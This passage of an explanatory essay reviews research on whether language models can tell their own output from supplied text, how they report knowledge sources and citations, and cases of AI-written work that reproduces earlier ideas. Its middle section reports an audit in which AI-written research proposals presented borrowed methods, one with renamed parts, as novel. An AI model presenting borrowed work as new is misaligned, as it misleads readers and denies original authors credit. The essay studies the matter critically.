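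In the first experiment, the models judged each word straight away. All six correctly identified every word of their own, but a model that always answered "my own" would have done the same. The results for the supplied words are more informative. Several models got all of them right in at least one version of the task, but the standard 12-billion-parameter Gemma got only 47.9% right in one version.

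Many of the errors began when a model failed to copy the supplied word. If a model receives "eggs", writes "toast" and then calls the word its own, it is arguably right about the word it wrote. The 12-billion-weight Gemma miscopied 63.2% of the supplied words when it did the whole task in one reply, but only 10.4% when the researchers spread the steps over four messages. However, its accuracy in judging the words it had copied correctly fell from 100% to 53.5% in the four-message version, so miscopying can't explain all of its mistakes.

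The second experiment was closer to the human task. Each model first worked through 10 or 20 word pairs, generating the second word itself in half of them and being given it in the rest. It then received the first word of each pair and judged where the second had come from. In some runs, the researchers told the model after each response whether it had been correct.

| | Supplied words judged correctly | Own words judged correctly | Estimated source memory | Estimated guesses of "supplied" |
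|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% | 15% | 72% |
| With feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% | 13% | 50% |

The first two columns are averages for the six models. The last two are rough estimates that use the reasoning of the multinomial model. Suppose a model knows the source of a share *d* of the words, whichever kind they are, and otherwise guesses "supplied" with probability *g*. Without feedback,

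*d* + (1 − *d*)·*g* = 0.763 for supplied words

*d* + (1 − *d*)·(1 − *g*) = 0.385 for the model's own words

Adding the two equations gives 1 + *d* = 1.148, so *d* is about 0.15 and *g* is about 0.72. On these assumptions, most of the correct answers about supplied words were guesses. Guessing had helped in the same way the students who seemed to remember which objects had been in the expected room.

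Even the 15% seems to come largely from one model. Ranjan and colleagues also calculated *d′*, a measure from signal detection theory of how well a judge tells two kinds of item apart, regardless of the judge's bias. Without feedback, *d′* was close to zero, the chance level, for most models. For Llama 3.3 70B it was 2.01 after 10 pairs and 1.62 after 20, which correspond to about 84% and 79% correct for an unbiased judge. One 27-billion-weight version of Gemma attributed all its own words to the user in 376 of 400 runs.

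Feedback removed the average bias towards "supplied", but it did not help the models tell the two kinds of word apart, and it made them miscopy more of the supplied words. The effect varied widely between models. Llama 3.3 70B improved slightly after 10 pairs, but the 12-billion-weight Gemma fell reliably below chance, with a *d′* of −0.95, or about 32% correct for an unbiased judge.

A model that is reliably wrong must be responding to something related to the right answer. The Gemma model may have had information about the source and reversed the labels, or it may have followed a pattern in the feedback. For example, a model that always repeated the last correct answer would do slightly worse than chance, because each block contained equal numbers of both kinds of word.

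As one would expect from the human findings, the models' confidence in the second experiment did not indicate whether their judgements were correct. Within a run, average confidence in correct and incorrect judgements differed by only 0.001 points on the six-point scale. Expressed confidence depended mostly on which model was answering.

### Comparing the models with people

People have a similar bias on this kind of task. According to *Monitoring what is real*, they credit words they produced themselves to an outside source more often than the reverse. The bias did not depend on how the experimenters presented the words or what the participants did while studying them. This may be because people remember little of the mental work of producing a word, so they conclude that it came from elsewhere. The "it had to be you" effect in experiments on cryptomnesia may involve a similar inference.

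The models' bias looks more like a default answer. It varied greatly between models and, on average, disappeared with feedback. Reversing the order of the two options had no reliable effect on accuracy, so the order did not cause the bias.

Ranjan and colleagues take the higher score for supplied words as support for the source monitoring framework, in which memories of outside events contain more perceptual detail. But both kinds of word reached the models as text, so it isn't clear what the extra detail would be. Most of the models also had a *d′* near zero, which means they were not distinguishing the two kinds of word, whichever kind they scored better on.

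Closely related words lead people to remember words that nobody said, such as "needle", but the models were slightly more accurate about closely related pairs. The comparison is loose because people completed a familiar pair from its first letter, while the models could choose any word, and the human studies differed in design and length.

Unlike people, the models still had the list in their prompt, so their errors were failures to use it, unless part of the prompt was missing. The researchers kept the software's default limit on how much of the conversation each model could receive, so the earliest pairs may have been cut from the longest conversations. This probably doesn't explain most of the errors, because Llama 3.3 70B did well in blocks of both lengths.

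We can't infer from these results how well the strongest commercial models would do. Even among the six models, size alone did not predict success. Llama 4, the largest, did about as well as much smaller models on several measures. It uses only some of its weights for each piece of text, and the researchers suggest that the number in use matters more than the total, but one such model is too little evidence to settle that. For now, checking the transcript is a better way to find out whether the user or the chatbot first proposed an idea than asking the chatbot.

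### Early evidence from knowledge conflicts

A model's answer may also combine text from the user with knowledge from its weights, and a reader often can't tell which parts came from which source. In *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of the source in the internal activity of four small open models.

They first recorded how each model completed a statement such as "Elvis Presley is a citizen of". They then put a contradictory claim in the prompt, such as that he was a citizen of Japan, and had the model complete the statement again. If it now wrote "Japan", it had used the prompt, and if it repeated its original answer, it had used its weights.

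The researchers trained probes to predict the source from the model's activity, then tested them on kinds of facts that were not in the probes' training data. The best probe was right 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It used the activity of Pythia-1.4B, a small research model, at the words that link the person to the answer ("is a citizen of"). The activity therefore contained information about the source before the model answered. Probes did no better than chance at the first word of the prompt, where the model had not yet processed the false claim.

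This result was a correlation, so it could not show whether the models used the information the probes found. The researchers also did not ask the models to name their source. They identified the source from the answer itself, so the experiment needed the prompt and the weights to give different answers, although in everyday use the two often give the same answer.

### Changing what the model has stored

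Afendulev and colleagues asked four open models where their answers had come from, and altered what the models had stored between the answer and the question about its source. The models were two versions of OLMo and two of Qwen3, with 7 to 32 billion weights.

Their experiments rely on the cache. As a model processes each piece of text, it stores numbers called keys and values in the cache at every layer, and uses them to process later text. These numbers depend on everything that came before, so the question "What is the capital of France?" leaves different numbers in the cache after a sentence about Paris than after a sentence about snow.

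The researchers started with 155 facts, such as capitals, painters and chemical symbols. They wrote several one-sentence documents for each fact and told the models to use a relevant document even if it contradicted their own knowledge. After answering, each model had to name either the document or its own knowledge as the source.

| Document | Answer to "What is the capital of France?" | Expected source report |
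|---|---|---|
| "The capital of France is Paris." | Paris | The document |
| "The capital of France is Tokyo." | Tokyo | The document |
| "The capital of Canada is Ottawa." | Paris | Own knowledge |
| "Snow melted slowly on the hills." | Paris | Own knowledge |

The researchers kept only the runs in which both the answer and the report were as expected. Between 92% and 100% of runs qualified, except when OLMo-3-7B received an irrelevant fact. In that case, 81–82% qualified, mainly because the model often refused to answer. Starting from known reports allowed the researchers to attribute any change to their own edits. Because of this selection, the results measure how edits affect reports, not how often models report their sources correctly.

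They first tested whether a model rereads the document when asked where its answer came from. After a model had read that the capital was Tokyo and answered "Tokyo", they deleted the document's part of the cache or replaced it with that of an irrelevant fact, leaving the cache for the question and answer unchanged. No report of the source changed in any of the four models, even though the models could quote the replacement document correctly. The reports also stayed the same when a model had answered "Paris" from its own knowledge and the researchers then inserted a document saying that the capital was Paris.

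Next they took two runs in which a model had answered "Paris", once with a document that said so and once with the sentence about snow. They copied the stored numbers for the question and answer from one run into the other and left the document unchanged. Every report of the source changed to match the run that the numbers came from. A model with only the sentence about snow now named the document as its source, and a model with the sentence about Paris now named its own knowledge.

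The transplant left every word of the conversation unchanged, so neither the answer nor the document alone could have determined the report. Copying numbers between runs with the same kind of document changed nothing. With longer Wikipedia paragraphs, 97.2–100% of reports followed the transplanted numbers.

The researchers then looked for a pattern shared by different facts. In the two smaller models, they calculated the average difference between the values stored after a supporting document and those stored after an irrelevant one. Adding or subtracting this difference reversed 98.9–100% of reports when the change was strong enough. The same difference worked for kinds of fact that they had not used to calculate it, while random changes of the same size reversed at most 1.1% of reports. In separate checks, a model with the altered cache could still quote the sentence about Tokyo and repeat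 its answer, "Tokyo", but it named its own knowledge as the source.

This pattern accounted for almost all of the transplant's effect. When the researchers transplanted everything while restoring the pattern's original strength in both the keys and the values, at most 1.1% of reports changed. When they transplanted only the pattern, at least 97.9% changed.

### A record of use, or of relevance?

In terms of the three explanations for a wrong source, these models had stored source-related information and used it in their reports. But Afendulev and colleagues leave open whether that information represents the model's use of the document or only the document's relevance to the question.

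Some results point towards relevance. In three of the four models, transplanting the numbers for the question alone changed at least 75% of the reports, while transplanting those for the answer alone changed at most 3%. A model processes the question before it writes the answer, so the numbers for the question can at most indicate where the answer is likely to come from, not what it actually drew on.

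The researchers also added or subtracted the pattern while the two smaller models were answering. When they pushed the models towards their own knowledge, 71% of OLMo's answers and 51% of Qwen's switched from the document's version to the model's own, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". When they pushed the other way, 85% and 73% switched to the document's version. In both cases the models had instructions to do the opposite. These results suggest that the pattern influences which source a model uses as well as which one it reports, though it affects the reports more reliably.

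If a relevant document usually determines the answer, a model that relies on a record of the document's relevance will usually report the answer's source correctly. Its report would be wrong when it ignores a relevant document and answers from its weights. Qwen2.5-7B may have made this kind of error when it cited passages for dates that Abbas and colleagues had removed from them, although that was a different model and task.

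The most difficult case for a source report is the first row of the table, where the document agrees with the model's existing knowledge. Researchers could test such cases by combining the two methods. They would first find questions where the model keeps its original answer even when they change the document, then restore the original document and ask the model for its source. If the model named its own knowledge as the source more often for these questions than for others, that would be evidence of self-access.

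### How a model decides to add a citation

In everyday use, models usually add a citation as they write instead of answering a separate question about the source. Van Dort and Heuss studied this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (*How Do LLMs Cite?*, 2026). They asked it factual questions, each with either a document that stated the answer or an unrelated document of the same form. They told it to add a numbered citation only for information from the document.

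After writing "The capital of Uganda is Kampala", the model could open a bracket for a citation or end the sentence. The researchers copied its internal activity at particular words and layers from a run with one document to a run with the other. They measured how much this changed how likely the model was to write the bracket rather than the full stop.

The question was the same in both runs, but copying the model's activity at just the word "Uganda" from one run to the other could restore or disrupt the citation. The researchers interpret this as the model marking the name as one that also appeared in the document and passing that mark to later processing. Many other components then contribute to the decision to cite. Disrupting one of them removed more than 60% of the model's tendency to cite, but no component could produce a citation on its own.

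The model's activity at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences on its citation. We might expect that activity to be especially important if the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from it. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the citation decision relies heavily on shallow cues such as matching names, and may run alongside the process that produces the answer.

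The experiment only partly supports that conclusion. The supporting document named Uganda and gave its capital, while the unrelated document did neither, so the document with the matching name was always the one with the answer. A document about Uganda's coffee exports could name the country without giving its capital. If the model cited that document for the capital, it would be much stronger evidence of name matching. The researchers also did not map how the model produced its answers, so they can't say how much that process overlaps with the one it uses to cite documents.

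These components do control citations to some extent. Strengthening them by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations with little effect on the answers. Weakening another set removed 9 of 13 citations that should not have been there. But strengthening the components by 20% did little for questions that needed several documents. The share of these 6,808 questions for which the model cited exactly the right set rose from 0.1% to only 2.4%, although some other answers named the right documents in a format that the scoring did not count.

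These results may help explain what Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation, a term that suggests the model settles on an answer and then looks for a document that supports it. In Llama-3.1-8B, some of the basis for the citation was already present when the model processed the question, before it wrote an answer. An unfaithful citation may therefore come from an early judgement that the document is relevant, without a later search for support.

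That would also fit the cache experiments, where most of the information behind a source report came from the question. The two studies used different models and different kinds of report, so the mechanisms may differ. But both suggest that a citation is better evidence that a document is about the right subject than that the model used it.

### Words put in the model's mouth

The models in the word-pair task had produced some of the words they were judging. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first published in 2025, describes an experiment in which Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether a model would accept as its own a word it had not produced.

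A developer can write part of a model's reply in advance, and this text then appears in the conversation as if the model had written it. Lindsey, for example, inserted "bread" as the reply of Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model, where the word made no sense. When asked about it afterwards, the model called the word an accident. On its own, this shows little, because anyone reading the conversation could see that "bread" was out of place.

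Lindsey then repeated the test, but added the internal pattern for "bread" to the model's activity at a point before the inserted word, as though the model had already been processing that idea. This time the model accepted the word as intentional. The text of the conversation was the same in both cases, so the difference must have come from the model's earlier internal activity. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly, and some other Claude models showed it more weakly.

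The pattern for "bread" seems to have misled the model much as squeezing and relaxing a handgrip misled people about who had solved an anagram. This is the clearest example of a model using information but misjudging it. It does not show that the model remembers forming an intention, because Lindsey did not establish how the model used its earlier activity.

"Bread" was also an easy word to disown. In ordinary conversations, a model is more likely to have to judge words it could plausibly have written, such as a user's edits to the model's draft. The experiments also added patterns to the model's activity, which does not happen in ordinary use, and Lindsey warns that it is unclear how far his results apply outside such artificial conditions.

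Another of his experiments is closer to an ordinary test of reality monitoring. While a model read an unrelated sentence, he added the pattern for a word such as "bread". He then asked it either to say what word it was thinking about or to copy out the sentence. All the models he tested did better than chance at distinguishing the added word from the sentence.

When Lindsey asked Claude Opus 4.1 whether it noticed an added concept, the model detected and correctly named the concept in only about 20% of trials, even under the best conditions. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an added concept. So when the model reported noticing something, a concept had probably been added, but its failure to report one was not evidence that none had been.

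Two follow-ups examined this ability to notice an added concept. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers added a concept during the first message and removed it before asking about it in the second. Under some prompts, the model's responses and internal activity still contained information about whether the researchers had added a concept and which one. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), which repeated Lindsey's test on two large open models, was more sceptical. The models could detect that something had changed but could not identify it, and they tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple".

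Neither result settles how a model decides whether an inserted word was its own. A general signal that something is unusual could be enough for the model to disown "bread". But such a signal less easily explains why the model accepted "bread" after Lindsey added the pattern for that word. Accepting it seems to require some match between the word and the earlier activity.

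## Case reports and audits: borrowed work presented as new

Researchers know who supplied every idea in a laboratory study, but outside the laboratory, someone who notices that a supposedly new work resembles an older one has to reconstruct how that happened. To call it cryptomnesia, they need evidence that the new work's creator had encountered the older work, was influenced by it, and sincerely believed the result was new. For a language model, they have to replace sincerity with something observable, such as whether the model presented the result as new when the task called for something new.

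### A medium, a schoolgirl and a songwriter

The psychologist Théodore Flournoy spent about five years attending the séances of a Geneva medium he called Hélène Smith, and described them in *From India to the Planet Mars* (1900). In her trances she spoke a "Martian" language, which Flournoy showed had the grammar of her native French. She also relived a past life as the wife of an Indian prince who had built a great fortress. Flournoy eventually found the prince and the fortress in an old and little-read history of India. He believed she was sincere, but his explanation depends on her having seen the book. There were copies in Geneva, though he couldn't show that she had ever opened one.

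Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, wrote "The Frost King" at eleven as a present for the director of a school for the blind. After it was published, readers noticed that it closely followed "The Frost Fairies" by Margaret Canby. In *The Story of My Life* (1903), Keller wrote that she had no memory of Canby's story. However, three years before Keller wrote "The Frost King", a friend had read to her from several books by spelling the words into her hand. The friend felt sure that Canby's book was among them, although she didn't remember reading that particular story. Keller had therefore probably encountered it, but people at the school disagreed about whether she was sincere. One teacher thought Keller had confessed to remembering the story, which Keller denied.

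Prior exposure to the source is clearest for George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord". In *Bright Tunes Music v. Harrisongs Music* (1976), an American judge ruled that it was the same song as the Chiffons' "He's So Fine" with different words. Harrison acknowledged having heard "He's So Fine", a hit in 1963. Both songs repeat one short musical phrase several times, then do the same with another. Neither phrase was unusual, but the judge considered the pattern highly distinctive, which makes coincidence less likely.

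The judge believed that Harrison had not copied the song deliberately and concluded that his subconscious had supplied it. This was one person's assessment of a witness who had good reason to deny copying. The ruling didn't depend on that assessment, because a person can infringe copyright without knowing that they are copying.

These cases are famous because somebody noticed the resemblance, so we can't use them to estimate how often cryptomnesia happens. Nobody counted the songs Harrison wrote without borrowing, or the borrowed tunes that no one recognised. Laboratory experiments do give rates, but for tasks such as naming animals or listing uses for a brick.

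### An audit of AI-written research proposals

For language models, researchers have counted cases of borrowed work. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for it in 50 AI-written research documents on language technology. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, wrote 36 of them as proposals for the study. The other 14 were examples earlier research teams had published to show what AI could do.

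The experts were told to presume plagiarism and search for the source. They gave a document 5 points if its method matched one or two earlier papers step for step, and 4 if it took a significant part of its method from two or three papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then emailed those papers' authors to ask whether they agreed.

The source authors confirmed a score of 4 or 5 for 12 of the 50 documents (24%), including seven that matched step for step. Counting cases where the source authors could not be reached, the total was 18 (36%). One of the step-for-step matches, a published example called "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", proposed the same technique as a 2023 paper but renamed the parts, so that a "weighted adjacency matrix" became a "resonance graph".

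The experts were told to presume plagiarism, so they probably saw more of it. In four cases source authors lowered an expert's score by two points or more, and the 24% takes those corrections into account. But source authors may also be quick to recognise their own work in someone else's. More seriously, the experts did not examine human-written proposals under the same instructions, so the audit can't show whether the AI systems borrowed more than people do. On the other hand, Gupta and Pruthi think the true rate could be higher than 24%, because the experts had limited time to search.

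Expert reviewers in an earlier study had missed the "resonance graph" match. They were scoring proposals for qualities such as novelty and feasibility, and on average they rated AI-written proposals as more novel than human-written ones. This resembles the false-fame experiments, in which people made fewer mistakes when they had to consider where they had come across a name, except that here the readers' judgement improved, not the model's.

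Of the published work on models, the audit comes closest to a generate-new task, because the system's job was to produce original ideas. But the system first searched for papers on the topic and gave them to Claude, so a borrowed method may have come from the prompt, the weights or both. A person who rewrites a paper open on the desk doesn't have cryptomnesia. To test for something like cryptomnesia, researchers would have to run the same audit on proposals that a model wrote without any papers in the prompt.

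The system also had a novelty check, in which Claude searched for papers similar to each proposal, compared the proposal with the ten closest, and discarded it if any was substantially the same. The check removed only about 1% of the proposals. To find out why such checks fail, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 existing papers as new proposals and asked two models to detect the copying.

| What the model had to work with | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
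|---|---|---|
| The proposal and the original paper | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The proposal and a search tool | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The proposal alone | 1.3% | 32.7% |

The models usually recognised a copy when they had the original beside it, but had much more trouble finding the original, especially from their own knowledge. Since every proposal in the test was a copy, the top-row score may be too high for a model that tends to call any two papers similar. GPT-4o may have scored higher in the bottom row because it had written the copies.

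Gupta and Pruthi also asked models for proposals with citations. In the few cases they examined, the models typically cited a handful of well-known papers, although Gupta and Pruthi didn't measure how often this happened. We would expect this from a model that has little information about the source and names a plausible one.

### Old solutions to "open" problems

Mathematics allows a stricter test of whether work is old, because proofs are easier to compare than research ideas. A website lists hundreds of problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left unsolved. "Open" on that site means little more than that a mathematician searched the internet for a solution and didn't find one.

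Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, gave 700 of these open problems to Aletheia, a research agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini model. Human mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of its answers. They judged 63 to be technically correct, but 50 of those answered a misreading of the problem, often a trivial one. That left 13:

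- For four problems, Aletheia's full or partial solution appeared to be new.
- For five, Aletheia reported that somebody had already published a solution.
- For the remaining four, Aletheia produced a solution of its own, and people later found an earlier one in the literature.

The count of new solutions was once as high as nine. It fell as the team and outside experts found more prior work, and it fell again after publication. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), an overview of AI in mathematics, gives an earlier count of five new solutions and eight old ones. Feng and colleagues found it harder to tell whether a solution already existed than to check whether it was correct.

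They checked Aletheia's written reasoning on the four rediscovered solutions to make sure it had not taken them directly from the published versions. But they acknowledge that the model could have absorbed a solution during training, perhaps from a text that repeated it. They call this danger "subconscious plagiarism", meaning that a model reproduces knowledge from its training without crediting the source.

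The solutions may also have been easy to rediscover. A passing remark in a 1981 paper answered one of the four problems, though the paper's authors seem not to have noticed. Another problem was a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese mathematics competition. Two other AI systems later found the same simple counterexample to the variant as Aletheia had. All of these systems may have learned from solutions to the competition question, or the counterexample may be one that any capable solver would try.

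Experiments on cryptomnesia use a chance baseline to account for such coincidences. A comparable test here would give the problem to a similar model trained without the published solution or anything based on it. Without that comparison, the four rediscoveries show that the risk exists, but not that Aletheia ever plagiarised.

It is also doubtful that Aletheia made any mistake about novelty. Its task was to resolve the problems, which it could do without claiming to be first, and the team counted a pointer to an existing solution as a success. The suggestion that a correct answer would be new came largely from the website's "open" label.

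### The enzyme dispute

In September 2026, Anthropic claimed that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system, and a scientist said that he had found it first. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credited the discovery to Claude "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

About 950 copies of Claude searched huge DNA databases for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. In 21 hours, they narrowed more than 200,000 candidates to 20. One copy noticed a long row of repeated DNA sequences beside the gene for one of these enzymes, in viruses that infect bacteria. Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA* reports that Claude then searched the scientific literature for earlier descriptions before Anthropic's scientists took over the laboratory work.

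Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports his account. His team had noticed the repeats more than a year earlier but had not published their findings. They had, however, regularly used Claude over the previous three years for tasks such as writing code and drafting manuscripts, and Mestre had given it drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes. He was also struck that Claude had picked out data from the same 2022 experiment his team had analysed. He worried that Anthropic had trained later models on what he had shared.

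Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its molecular biologists could not see them, and that it knew of no earlier published work on the system. Its scientists also have a record of the search. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report that Claude found the enzymes by reading the DNA directly and recognising the unusual repeats. They link this to signals inside the model (Mythos 5) that respond to repeated DNA.

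That is good evidence of how Claude spotted the pattern, since anyone who reads the sequence closely can see the repeats, but weaker evidence of why Claude thought the pattern worth pursuing. Training can make a model favor one candidate over another without any sign of this in what it writes. For the same reason, Aletheia's written reasoning couldn't rule out an influence from training.

In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Mestre says he can't prove that Anthropic took his work. He now thinks it more likely that the company's scientists brought more prior knowledge and direction to the search than "autonomous discovery" suggests. Anthropic's team gave the agents five example enzymes to start from, but did not describe the exact prompts. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, the company accepts that earlier research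 had identified the enzyme, and claims only to have discovered the repeats beside it.

Information could also have reached the model through a source other than private conversations. A biotechnology company that Mestre once advised filed a patent in 2023 covering several reverse transcriptases, including ones he had found. If the filing became public in time, it could have been in the training data, although *The Irish Times* does not report that it described the repeats. Two groups searching for the same kind of enzyme may also have found the same thing independently, and Mestre allows that "coincidences happen".

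An outside search of Mythos 5's training data for Mestre's drafts could test his original worry directly. Without one, the public evidence doesn't establish that the model had been exposed to his findings, so calling this cryptomnesia would assume the point in dispute. Claude's literature search can't settle the matter either, because even a perfect search would have missed an unpublished manuscript. Claude could have been right that nobody had published the finding and still not have been the first to make it.

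### Prior exposure and claims of novelty

Researchers can sometimes establish what a model was exposed to much more reliably than they can for a person. Flournoy could find a book in a library but couldn't find out whether his medium had read it. If a model's developer publishes the training data, researchers can search it for the book and use tracing methods to help estimate whether the book influenced the output. They can also give the model the same request hundreds of times, or train another model without the book. They can't test in the same way whether George Harrison would have written his song without hearing the Chiffons.

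In practice this advantage is often unavailable, because the public can't search the training data behind commercial models such as Claude and Gemini. Sometimes the output alone is enough to show copying. The Atlantic's *AI's Memorization Crisis* (2026) describes research at Stanford and Yale in which commercial models from four companies reproduced long passages of books, and in a few cases nearly the whole text. Matches that long can't be coincidence. Some output also closely paraphrased a book, which a search for exact matches would miss.

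But the researchers used prompts designed to extract these passages. A person who recites a poem on request isn't claiming to have written it. The experiments show that models retain the books, which cryptomnesia would require, but they don't show that models mistake the contents for something new.

The same caution applies when nobody has asked for a source. Participants in Brown and Murphy's experiments knew to avoid old answers, so an old answer meant they had failed to recognise it or to check. A model that uses someone's argument in an essay may have had no instruction to avoid old ideas or to credit them. The missing credit might come from wrongly judging the argument to be new, but it might equally come from making no judgement about novelty at all.

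Martin (2026), in *Automated plagiarism*, argues that calling a model a plagiarist is still useful because its output does what a human plagiarist's does, whether or not it is intentional. That is reasonable when the question is who deserves credit, since the original author goes uncredited either way, but it is less helpful for explaining the error. Martin also counts it as plagiarism when a model takes a reference from a text other than the one it cites. On that view, a model that learned about the double helix from a textbook and cites Watson and Crick has plagiarised the textbook, even though it has sent the reader to the right paper.

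The cases therefore differ in how well they fit cryptomnesia.

| Case | Had met the earlier work? | Presented the result as new? | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hélène Smith | Possibly | Yes, as a past life | Possible cryptomnesia |
| "The Frost King" | Probably | Yes | Probable cryptomnesia, if Keller was sincere |
| "My Sweet Lord" | Yes | Yes | Cryptomnesia, if Harrison was sincere |
| AI-written proposals | Probably, in training or in the prompt | Yes, the task required it | Similar to cryptomnesia if the idea came from the weights |
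| Rediscovered Erdős solutions | Unknown | Not clearly | Missing credit or independent discovery |
| Enzyme system | Disputed | Yes, after a literature search | Not established |
| Passages from books | Yes | No | Retention without a claim of novelty |

A person who uses a model's output can also fail to credit a source without having forgotten it. In *The Provenance Problem*, Earp, Yuan and colleagues (2025) imagine a scholar who accepts a paragraph from a chatbot, unaware that it follows the argument of an obscure 1975 paper. They call this "AI-mediated cryptomnesia". The term better fits their human comparison, in which a senior colleague read the paper decades ago, forgot it, and now passes on its idea to the scholar as advice. Even then, only the colleague has cryptomnesia, because the scholar never knew the paper and simply trusted the advice.

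Earp and colleagues point out that the chatbot might have produced the argument even if the 1975 paper had never existed, in which case it is less clear that the scholar owes the paper's author anything. If the paper did shape the paragraph, disclosing the use of AI stops the scholar from taking undue credit but doesn't credit the author. The scholar may also forget that the idea came from the chatbot, and so credit neither the author nor the chatbot. People in Zindulka and colleagues' experiment often claimed a chatbot's ideas as their own.
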